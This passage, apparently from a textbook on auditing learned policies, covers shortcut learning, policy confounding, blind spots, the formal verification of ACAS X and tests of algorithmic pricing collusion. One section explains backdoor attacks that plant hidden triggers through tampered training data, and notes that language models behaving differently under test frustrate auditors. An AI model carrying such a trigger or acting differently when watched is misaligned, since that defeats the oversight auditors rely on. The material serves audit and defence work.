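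Recent work finds similar coincidences outside games. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Most of the horizontal pulls had happened in front of a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and maths questions by running code. The factual questions in training contained a formatting cue, and when the cue appeared in a maths question, the agent searched the web. The paper compares the error rate of the worst group of questions with the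 overall average, which can reveal the shortcut if "maths question with the cue" is one of the groups.

### Habits that make information look unnecessary

In CoinRun, the designers created a misleading coincidence by putting the coin at the end of the level. A policy can also create one through its own behaviour, even where the environment has none. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

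The main example is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, which it can remember but not see again. Reaching the matching goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. A trained agent settles on one route for green, for example the upper one, and the other for purple. From then on, being on the upper route implies that the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal without losing anything.

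The formal definition compares two ways of arriving in a place:

$$R^{\pi}(\text{green goal})=+1,\qquad R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\text{green goal}))=\pm 1$$

On the left, the agent reaches the green goal by following its policy, so the signal must have been green. The "do" on the right means that somebody puts the agent at the goal regardless of the signal, so the reward could take either value. Confounding occurs when the two sides differ.

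To test for it, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one route to the other. PPO agents that did well in the normal maze then often chose the wrong goal. Their scores in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as they settled on fixed routes. Their scores in the normal maze stayed high, so the ordinary training curve would not have revealed the habit as it formed.

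They also tested the policy in each cell by giving the network the same recent observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the colour swapped, and comparing the action probabilities. After 100,000 training steps, the swap made a difference only at the start. An auditor can copy this test directly, but needs the right list of states. Here a state is a cell together with the remembered signal. Logs of normal runs contain "upper route, green" and "lower route, purple", and the errors are in the other two combinations.

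Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows how informative cases disappear from the training data as a policy improves. In a corridor, an agent has to fetch a key at one end before opening a door at the other, and it can see whether it has the key. When its policy picks the right move half the time, the agent lacks the key on 16.8% of its visits to the cell by the door. This falls to 1.8% when the policy picks the right move 70% of the time, and at 90% it rounds to zero, leaving almost no examples in the training data that show the key matters.

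Suau proposes training on the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average value of the state as the network represents it. This makes the updates larger for unusual cases. Agents trained this way did well in altered versions of three test environments, whereas agents trained on plain Q-values did badly. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in every batch, which removes the benefit. All three environments are tiny grids built to show the effect, and Suau makes no claims about larger tasks. Random disturbances during training are less dependable. Overriding 20% of actions at random fixed the problem for PPO in the two-goal maze but not in the corridor.

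### Situations that look the same to the policy

The corridor agent received the relevant information but learned to ignore it. Other policies never receive the information they need, like the one-camera robot that can't see the child behind a door. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car keeps driving when it should pull over for an ambulance, and more training in that simulator would not help.

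A blind spot is a simulator state for which at least one matching real situation makes the policy's action unacceptable. One unacceptable action therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but a hundred acceptable ones don't rule it out, because the action could still be unacceptable in the next matching situation.

In one experiment, an agent learned a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which it steers a bird between pipes. The test version had copper and steel pipes, which the agent couldn't tell apart, and it lost 100 points for flying high near the copper ones. A simulated expert labelled some of the agent's actions, and a classifier used the labels to predict blind spots, where the agent would ask the expert what to do. An agent that never asked scored −319, and one that always asked scored 12.7. When the labels came from an expert who interrupted the agent's mistakes, the agent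 asked 21% of the time and scored −147.

The results depended heavily on which states were labelled. When the expert demonstrated the task and then judged the agent's differing actions leniently, the agent asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than if it had never asked. The expert had flown low, where the agent's choices were harmless, so the classifier marked those states as safe and the agent flew high without asking.

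Blind spots are the only fault here that a complete list of the policy's inputs and actions can't reveal, because every action looks reasonable for its input. The auditor has to ask which real situations produce the same input and judge the action in each. An average measured in the simulator doesn't reveal blind spots either. An average measured in real use falls if the hidden difference is common and harmful, as with the copper pipes, but it doesn't show which fact is missing from the input.

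### Responses planted in the training data

All of these faults arise by accident, but an attacker can also plant one on purpose. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, then takes an action the attacker chose. The trigger works much like the white background in the bookshelf task, except that the attacker picks one that testers are unlikely to try.

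Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, calculate how much searching this can require. They construct an environment with $M$ branches and $M$ possible policies, each of which acts unusually on just one secret branch. Every step earns the same reward whatever the policy does, so all the policies have identical returns and no number of test runs scored by return can tell them apart. An auditor who makes $n$ queries, each showing the exact action probabilities in one state, identifies the right policy with probability at most

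$$\frac{n+1}{M}$$

because each query rules out only one branch and leaves the auditor guessing among the rest. With a million branches, 10,000 queries give a 1% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes about 950,000. If the auditor sees only sampled actions and the trigger merely shifts their probabilities, the number of samples needed also grows with the inverse square of that shift.

The result holds for policies that differ in few, well-hidden places. Shihab and colleagues stress that auditing can be easy even with a huge number of candidates if each query reveals a lot. Their environment is also artificial because the odd action doesn't lower the return. A real backdoor may well cause a bad return when it fires, but the average will show this only if the trigger comes up in testing.

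In a list of actions, a backdoor would appear as a single exception among normal actions, and it may not occur in a rare state or fit a wider pattern. Language models that act differently when they detect a test pose a related problem, because the auditor's queries can change the behaviour. For an ordinary backdoor, the practical way to shorten the search is to reduce $M$, for instance by searching the training data for patterns that always come with the same unusual action and querying those first.

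## Checking the prescribed action in every state of a finite list

A planted trigger is hard to find when an auditor can afford few queries and has to guess where to spend them. If the list of states is short enough, nobody has to guess. The cliff grid takes 37 queries, and they turn up the arrow in row 2, column 6 whether or not any run ever passes that cell. Longer lists need more computing time but the same steps, which the next section applies to two pricing policies:

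1. Fix the variables that make up the state, including anything the policy remembers.
2. Cut each continuous variable into bins, or choose grid points along it. The list then holds every combination of values.
3. Decide whether unreachable states count.
4. Write the audit criterion, preferably before looking at any of the policy's actions.
5. Query the policy in every listed state and mark each answer as a pass or a violation. If the policy is random, record its action probabilities.
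6. Group the violations. Neighbouring states that fail in the same way usually share a cause.
7. Trace each group to its cause, which may be thin training data, a badly set reward, a wrong simulator or an overly strict criterion.

### Which states to list and what counts as wrong

If the auditor trusts a model of the environment, a computer can list the reachable states. The software COOL-MC starts in the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state to which that action can lead, and repeats until nothing new turns up. Fixing the policy's choices in this way turns the decision process into a chain with no decisions left in it:

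$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such chains, can then work out the chance that a run ever enters a forbidden state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied one to a learned policy that schedules repairs for three bridges from a shared budget. Over 20 years, the policy had a 3.5% chance of violating the safety requirement, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. The calculation has no sampling error, but the deterioration rates were artificial, so the 3.5% applies only to the model and not to any real bridge.

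A list built this way leaves out off-path states. An auditor who expects disturbances should add them to the transition rule, as the cliff grid's slippery mode does, before building the list.

Chess endgames give an auditor a nearly ideal criterion, the tablebase, which lists the outcome under best play for every position with up to some small number of pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A move is a mistake if it turns a won position into a drawn or lost one. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tablebases to judge human players in this way.

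Most criteria contain a chosen threshold. Festor and colleagues had no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure when they wrote their hazard rules for sepsis treatment, so they repeated the count over a range of cut-offs. An auditor should do the same, because a violation that appears at only one threshold is weak evidence against the policy.

### An aircraft collision table with 649 billion points

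The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), developed under US Federal Aviation Administration leadership, advises pilots when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. It gives only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb", and otherwise reports "clear of conflict". Its core is a table that scores each possible piece of advice in each configuration of the two aircraft.

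The developers computed this table by optimisation rather than learning it from data. They wrote a Markov decision process with probabilities for how aircraft climb, descend and turn. They gave near collisions a large negative value and each piece of advice a small negative value, since alerts distract pilots. They then computed the scores with dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from outcomes. An auditor faces the same difficulty as with a learned policy, because no one wrote the entries by hand or can read them all.

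Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table at every grid point, leaving out one recently added piece of advice. These variables make up the state:

| Variable | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Direction of relative horizontal motion | 187 |
| Speed of relative horizontal motion | 37 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
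| Own vertical speed | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 25 |
| Vertical separation | 45 |
| Current advice, and whether the pilot seems to be following it | 33 |

Multiplying the number of values for each variable gives 648,591,384,375 points. Vertical separation goes in steps of 50 feet between −400 and +400 feet, where mistakes matter most, and the steps widen to as much as 4,000 feet outside that range.

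The goal is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Whether "climb" is the right advice at a given point depends on the next half-minute, which can unfold in infinitely many ways because pilots can follow the same advice more or less briskly. Simulating a thousand futures per point at a million simulations a second would take about 20 years and still leave some cases unchecked.

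Jeannin and colleagues used geometry instead. Suppose the advice is to climb at speed $v_f$ and the aircraft's present vertical speed $v_0$ is lower than that. They assume that the pilot accelerates upwards by at least $a$, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until reaching $v_f$. The lowest height a complying pilot can have after $t$ seconds is then

$$h_{\min}(t)=\begin{cases}v_0t+\tfrac12at^2 & \text{while } t<(v_f-v_0)/a\\[2pt] v_ft-\dfrac{(v_f-v_0)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

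Let the intruder be at horizontal distance $r$, closing at speed $r_v$, and at height $h$, with all heights and vertical speeds measured relative to the intruder's own vertical motion. The advice is safe if, at every moment $t$,

$$|r-r_vt|>500\quad\text{or}\quad h<h_{\min}(t)-100$$

The safe region for that advice consists of the configurations in which the intruder is either far enough away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the lowest path the pilot could be flying.

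The condition still covers every moment $t$, so the team rewrote it as a few inequalities without $t$. They used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to show that the two versions are equivalent. They also proved that no near collision can happen if all advice satisfies the condition and the aircraft move as the model assumes. Checking a point then takes only arithmetic. At a million points a second, the whole list would take about seven and a half days.

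An adapted version of the condition covers pilots who react late and may accelerate up or down at a third of gravity during the delay. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe if at least one piece of advice would still be safe one second later.

### What the check found

With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's advice was either safe or had no safe alternative at 97.7% of the points. The other 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advice could lead to a near collision and different advice would have been safe.

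The 97.7% is not a safety rate, because it includes situations in which a near collision may be unavoidable, and the published totals don't separate these from the safe ones. It is also a share of grid points, which has little to do with how often real aircraft meet each configuration. There were 15.6 billion counterexamples with a pilot who reacts immediately, slightly more than with the slower pilot. This is probably because a slow pilot leaves more points with no safe advice at all, and those points are counted in the 97.7%.

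In one counterexample from the run without a delay, two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot did anything, the aircraft would swap heights after 12 seconds and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically ten seconds later. ACAS X advises "do not climb". The pilot levels off within about six seconds while the intruder keeps descending, and when the aircraft meet, they are 67 feet apart.

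When the team inspected the table, they found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet horizontally, so the developers began improving that part of the system.

In another case, the table gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot starts climbing in the next second, even the strongest available advice to descend comes too late.

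Nobody can read 15 billion such cases, so Jeannin and colleagues planned to sort them into categories and turn them into simulation tests. Two natural categories to start with are advice that creates a danger and advice that fails to remove one, since the developers would look for their causes in different places.

### What the check assumed

The safe regions assume that both aircraft fly straight and that the intruder never changes its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. The safe regions also assume perfect sensors and a single intruder without its own collision avoidance system. The check covered only the score table, not the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

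That leaves out pilots whose reactions interfere with each other. In 2002, two airliners collided near Überlingen in Germany even though their older warning systems had issued instructions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treat an encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They prove that one pilot can avoid a near collision from certain regions even if the other changes vertical speed or heading within set limits.

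The criterion is also conservative because it assumes that the pilot follows each piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X can issue new advice every second and would have corrected itself in many of the counterexamples. A pass is therefore strong evidence of safety within the model, but a violation needs further checking because it may be a false alarm. It is unknown how many of the 15 billion counterexamples are false alarms, which makes the real faults among them harder to find.

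The check also covers only the grid points, but real aircraft are nearly always between them. ACAS X scores actions there by interpolating between the scores at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight. Suppose "climb" scores 0 at one grid point and −10 at the next, "descend" scores −10 and 0, and "level off" scores −3 at both. Levelling off is not the best choice at either point, but it becomes the best choice halfway between them, where it still scores −3 and the other two actions both score −5.

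An auditor who checks only the grid points can miss advice that the table gives between them. If all corners of a cell have the same best advice, that advice is also best everywhere inside, because the scores there are weighted averages of the corner scores. For cells whose corners have different best advice, Jeannin and colleagues proposed flagging any cell in which some advice is unsafe at one point and optimal at another, then splitting the flagged cells into smaller ones. Neural-network versions of the table lack this regularity between points, so checking them requires the proof methods for continuous state spaces.

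### Drawing the whole policy

An action map shows how a policy's prescribed action varies with two variables, which a pass-or-fail count doesn't show. Each variable has an axis, and a colour or symbol marks the action, as in the table of arrows for the cliff grid. An auditor can look for islands of one action inside another, ragged borders where smooth ones would make sense, and borders parallel to an axis, which mean that the policy ignores the variable on that axis in that region.

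When a state has more than two variables, each map shows two of them and holds the rest fixed. Plotting ACAS X by horizontal distance and vertical separation would take about 143 million maps, so maps of a policy that size are useful mainly for examining the states around a known violation.

Arrow maps suit policies that move something through a space. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 block. To draw a map, they put the mouse on each open square, ran the network and recorded its action probabilities. The horizontal part of each arrow is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and the vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. For one maze and one cheese position,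 the map covers every state.

The maps show that "the mouse heads for the corner" is too simple a description of this network. In some mazes, the arrows lead past the cheese to the top right, and in others they lead to the cheese. In still others, only the arrows close to the cheese point towards it, and the rest point to the top of the maze. Sometimes the mouse ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner.

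To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, the team examined about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the two routes split. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when any of these was shorter. The effect of the last distance is surprising, because the mouse has to walk around walls, so only the number of steps should matter. The evidence for it is weaker than for the other two, and in one repeat sample the model did just as well without it.

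Arrows can also mislead. If the mouse is equally likely to go left or right, the two directions cancel, and the square looks as if the mouse would stay put.

The maze study also shows how step 7 can work when the policy is a network with no table to inspect. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers computed from the image) followed the position of the cheese. The team replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, but the 11% means they also affect the choice in some other way.

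Mishra and colleagues surveyed three researchers, then built PolicyExplainer for states that aren't locations. One panel shows each state as a dot coloured by the chosen action, with similar states close together. Others show the features of selected states, the run that follows from a state, and the Q-value of every available action. The user can click on an action to ask why the policy chose it, why the policy didn't choose another, or when the policy chooses that action. The answers come from a decision tree that agrees with the policy in at least 99% of states.

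In the worked example, a robot has to bring two boxes to a goal. It has room for both but has learned to carry one at a time. The user sees a run in which the robot, already holding a box, reaches the other one and moves on without it. By the policy's own Q-values, picking it up would have been only slightly worse. The user then asks when the robot picks up boxes, and the tool returns the rule that the robot does so only when carrying nothing, which the user could not have learned from any single state.

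Ten graduate students all preferred the tool to written explanations, and rated it higher for ease and for trust in the agent. The ratings don't show whether it helps people catch faults, and it is doubtful that more trust helps an auditor. The tool also can't cover every state when the state space is continuous. For a problem about HIV drugs, Mishra and colleagues kept only the 568 states ranked most important.

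### Bin width, missing variables and borrowed criteria

A grid can step over a fault. If a faulty region is $w_i$ wide along variable $i$ and the grid points are $\Delta_i$ apart, the chance that a randomly placed grid hits it is

$$\prod_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{w_i}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

If a violating region is 30% as wide as the grid spacing in each of three variables, the grid has a 2.7% chance of hitting it. Halving the spacing raises the chance to about 22% but takes eight times as many queries. When violations appear as isolated points, each probably belongs to a region about as small as the spacing, and the grid will have missed others like it. The test that takes the fewest queries is to halve the spacing in one part of the list and check for new violations between points that passed.

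Bins also cause trouble when the policy uses them, as the AI Clinician does with its four-hour summaries. Jeter and colleagues point out that, within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can plummet, then recover after a doctor gives vasopressors. The summary may show normal pressure together with vasopressors, and the policy could learn that patients with normal pressure need them. An audit of the 750 states can't reveal this, since the drop in pressure is missing from every row.

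COOL-MC can measure how precise a policy's inputs need to be. The user rounds one input to coarse bins, rebuilds the chain and recomputes the probability of a violation. If the probability barely changes, coarse bins are good enough for that input.

If a deterministic policy gives different actions for the same row of the list, it depends on a variable that the list leaves out. If the same action in the same row leads to very different results in the logs, the environment may depend on a missing variable. ACAS X avoids one such gap by including the current advice in the state. Without it, a pilot already climbing on instruction and one who has had no advice could be in the same row.

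The hardest mistake to notice is judging the policy's actions by the same reward it was built to maximise. If the auditor of ACAS X had asked whether the table always picks the highest-scoring advice, all 649 billion points would have passed, because the system chooses its advice that way. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy that was optimal under its reward, reaching the highest possible chance of survival in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. Gross then removed inputs one at a time to see which ones changed the policy's behaviour, and found that it relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's condition. Such a policy may do badly with patients whose earlier treatment followed a different pattern.

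A list with no violations is therefore a reason to look at where the criterion came from. A criterion can also lose its independence later, if it is used to change the system. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for violating their hazard rules and then counted violations of the same rules, so the improvement partly measures whether the penalty worked. Jeannin and colleagues suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by giving unsafe advice a prohibitive score. After that, a check against the same regions would mostly confirm that the scores were entered correctly, and a fresh audit would need a different criterion. Even their original check assumes, as ACAS X does, that a pilot who follows advice accelerates by at least a quarter of g, so it can't expose table entries that are dangerous only for pilots who respond more gently.

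## A worked audit of two pricing policies

Pricing software is a good subject for the seven steps because two pairs of policies can produce the same prices for years and still differ in most of their entries. Competition authorities worry that competing firms' programs could learn to keep prices high without their owners agreeing to it, so they need to know why a high price persists. One possibility is that each firm's program would respond to a price cut with cuts of its own, which makes cutting unprofitable. Economists use the word collusion only for this case. Another is that the programs never learned that a lower price would earn more.

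### Two firms, two prices, sixteen policies

Firms A and B sell similar products. In every period, they simultaneously choose a High or Low price. The profits below come from a version of this game that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analysed in *Artificial Collusion* (2022).

| | B charges High | B charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges High | 0.3375 each | A 0.1180, B 0.3679 |
| A charges Low | A 0.3679, B 0.1180 | 0.2229 each |

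Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more in the current period by charging Low, so two firms that ignored the future would both charge Low, which makes it the competitive price. If both charge High, each earns 51% more than if both charge Low.

Each policy remembers only the last period, so there are four states, written here as (own last price, rival's last price). A deterministic policy gives a price for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 policies. Eight of them prescribe High after (High, High). Once both firms have charged High, any of the 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of such policies keeps both prices High forever, and the price records and profits are identical in all 64. Here are four of the eight policies:

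| Policy | After (High, High) | After (High, Low) | After (Low, High) | After (Low, Low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | High | High | High | High |
| High only after (High, High) | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Copy the rival | High | Low | High | Low |
| High after equal prices | High | Low | Low | High |

Only the first column is on-path. An auditor can see some of the others by forcing a price cut. Suppose both firms use the same policy and have been charging High. In period 1 the auditor makes A charge Low, and from period 2 both firms follow their policies again. A enters period 2 in state (Low, High) and B in state (High, Low). The table gives A's price first.

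| Policy of both firms | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Result | Change in A's discounted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | High, High | High, High | High, High | Immediate return | +0.03 |
| High only after (High, High) | Low, Low | Low, Low | Low, Low | Permanent Low | −2.15 |
| Copy the rival | High, Low | Low, High | High, Low | Alternation | −1.83 |
| High after equal prices | Low, Low | High, High | High, High | Return after one Low period | −0.08 |

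The last column uses a discount factor of 0.95, at which charging High forever is worth 6.75 to each firm. If its rival always charges High, A profits from the cut and could repeat it in every period. Nothing deters A from cutting, even though the price is as high as in the other three rows.

### Entries that the forced cut misses

In the last row, B visits (High, High), (High, Low) and (Low, Low) but never (Low, High), so the test never reads B's entry for that state. It doesn't read A's entry for (High, Low) either, for the same reason. Each unread entry could be either price, so four pairs of policies produce this trace.

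Den Boer and colleagues use one of these pairs as a counterexample. A charges High except after (Low, High), and B charges High except after (High, Low). If the auditor forces A to cut, one Low period follows and prices recover, just as in the table. If the auditor forces B to cut instead, A keeps charging High, prices recover at once, and B gains 0.03. Only A is punished for cutting, so B could charge Low forever and earn 0.3679 per period, which makes B's policy a poor reply to A's.

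Forcing each firm to cut its price in turn would catch this case. The one-shot deviation test is more thorough. In every state, for each firm, the auditor compares the Q-value of the prescribed price with the Q-value of every other price, keeping both policies fixed from the next period on. If no one-period change is profitable in any state, then neither is any longer series of changes, and the pair of policies is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither firm could gain by switching policies when play starts from the usual prices.

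The difference matters for two firms that copy each other's prices. A would lose money by cutting its price from (High, High), so the pair passes the on-path test. But if A does cut, B does better to keep charging High in period 2. That would restore the high price permanently and is worth 6.75 to B, while copying A starts an alternation worth 4.92. The copying policy therefore fails the test in (High, Low).

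With two prices, the test takes eight comparisons per pair. Den Boer and colleagues checked all 256 pairs for those in which each policy is the best reply to the other from every state. At a discount factor of 0.95, with few random price changes, they found three: both firms always charge Low, both charge High only after (High, High), or both charge High only after equal prices. So only two of the 64 pairs with a steady high price pass the test.

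### Fifteen prices

The best-known experiment on learned pricing policies is much larger. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes two programs that set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, was about 1.93. The state was the last price each program had set, so each program had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 state-action cells.

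The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimated Q-value for every cell. After each period, a program updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The program normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random, and does so less often over time. Training ended when both programs' preferred prices had stayed the same in every state for 100,000 periods.

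Calvano and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each of 10,000 combinations of learning settings. They measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{mean profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The policies behind these similar figures were very different. In the combination they examined most closely, the two programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices kept cycling.

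Averaging the policies is no better. Calvano and colleagues report that the average policy over all sessions is almost flat and sets fairly competitive prices everywhere, because the usual price and the responses to other prices differ from session to session. When they paired trained programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before the programs adapted. The walking robots that fell when they took over from one another had a similar problem.

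There are 15⁴⁵⁰ possible pairs of policies, a number with 530 digits, so enumerating them all is impossible. Auditing one trained pair is still easy, because freezing the rival's policy leaves an ordinary decision problem with 225 states. Calvano and colleagues solved this problem for each program and compared the learned policy with the best reply. In the combination they examined closely, both programs were playing best replies on-path in about half of sessions, and subgame perfection was very rare. The average loss from imperfect play was 0.2% of the attainable payoff on-path and 1.8% over all states. A policy that lost 20% in 20 states and nothing in the other 205 would also average about 1.8%.

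### The forced price cut

To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period to the level that earned it the most in that period. The rival responded by cutting its own price. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing the cutter's discounted profit by 3–4%.

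They repeated the test for every possible price cut. When both programs had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut was deep or shallow. After a shallow cut, the program that had made it also went lower in the next period. If prices were just drifting back to their usual level, they should have started rising immediately.

A control experiment supports the same reading. Programs with no memory can't respond to a price cut, and their profit gains were small. Programs with a low discount factor give little weight to the later losses a response would cause. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, of which up to about 12 points could come from rounding prices to the grid.

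Calvano and colleagues also drew the joint behaviour of a trained pair as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow to the state that follows. In 92% of sessions, all 225 nodes eventually led to the usual prices. When every path ends there, prices return after a cut, a rise or a random jump by both firms, so their return after a forced cut doesn't by itself show that the programs respond to cuts in particular.

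### The dispute over what the test shows

Den Boer and colleagues objected that the published price paths and the box plots of their spread summarized the sessions, so individual ones might zigzag in ways nobody would call punishment. They wanted a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme and a count of the sessions that met it. Their two-price counterexample also shows that policies that aren't in equilibrium can produce even a perfect-looking price path.

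They also trained Q-learning programs on the two-price game. Of 1,000 sessions, 41% ended with both firms charging High after equal prices, 2.4% with both charging High only after (High, High), and 3.6% with both always charging Low. The other 53% ended in pairs of policies that were not equilibria. Both firms still charged High about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from a collusive equilibrium.

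The counterexample is correct, but Calvano and colleagues had more evidence than price paths. If a program never responded to cuts, the best reply would be to undercut it in every period. In the two-price game, a firm that failed to do so would lose about 8% of its attainable profit. The average on-path loss was 0.2%, so this could have happened in only a small share of sessions. In sessions where both programs play exact best replies at prices well above the competitive level, something must make a cut unprofitable, or they would cut. Evidence from the forced cut is weakest for the remaining sessions, where the programs played only approximate best replies.

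They question whether the profit gain measures collusion. A pair of policies that always charges High scores 1 without any threat of punishment. The score also depends on the price list, in which 13 of the 15 prices are above the competitive price. Two firms picking prices at random from that list would earn profits about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. On a list centred on the competitive price, they would earn less than under competition.

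The profit gain covers only the period after training, which would not matter if learning were quick. But training takes at least 400,000 periods, and at a discount factor of 0.95 everything after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to a firm's discounted profit. The programs price almost entirely at random during those 165 periods. A firm could also earn more with other software. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard method that shifts gradually towards prices that have earned more. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learning rival raised its discounted profit gain from 0.49 to 0.62 by switching from Q-learning to Exp3, and the rival's fell to 0.26.

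Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, answered a different group of critics, who had found high prices among programs that could not collude. They showed that the result depends on how the programs explore. In a market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, memoryless programs that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price on the list. Programs that started with inflated Q-values, and tried other prices only as those estimates fell, settled at much higher prices. The forced-cut test distinguished two kinds of high price that look alike to an auditor who sees only prices. Punishment supported the high prices of patient programs with memory that explored at random, but not those of memoryless programs with inflated starting values.

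The 2023 paper also discusses an awkward finding by Epivent and Lambin, that the programs start a price war after a price rise as well as after a cut. Calvano and colleagues still count this as collusion, because the policy "High only after (High, High)", extended to more prices, would also respond to a rise with Low. They admit it is puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) accepts that punishment needn't follow only price cuts. Its audit tests whether the response enforces a particular price path, whether following that path is profitable, and whether prices return only because the state space forces them to.

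*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) examined the responses to a forced price cut run by run and found the reward-punishment pattern in every run it kept. This partly answers the objection about averaging, but the paper kept only the runs that had reached equilibrium play.

The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but says it does so too slowly to matter to the firm. It adds that competitors have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings and price list, which suggests that they would need an explicit cartel agreement first. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of settings as a game in itself. It proposes a statistical test for whether two price streams come from Q-learning programs whose settings are best replies to each other.

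### Audits by an outside authority

A researcher can read every entry of a simulated policy, but a competition authority may have only some past prices. Calvano and colleagues suggested that agencies could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a replica of its market.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines whether an authority could detect collusion using only a graph of a policy's responses to different prices, without knowing the demand, the competitive price or how the firm trained its software. To find useful signs of collusion, the paper starts with a small market in which all the Nash equilibria are known.

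An authority that builds such a graph has to know which variables the software uses. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when firms change prices at different times, the outcome depends strongly on what the algorithms condition their prices on. The software may also use demand. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated Q-learning programs that could observe demand. When future profit had a high weight, the programs charged the same high price at every level of demand, so a test that varied only demand would not reveal how they respond to a rival's price cut.

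Other proposals need no access to the software. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) introduced an audit based on a seller's own records, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, extended it. Both use calibrated regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently replacing each of its prices with some other price:

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_t}\big[u_t(\sigma(p))-u_t(p)\big]$$

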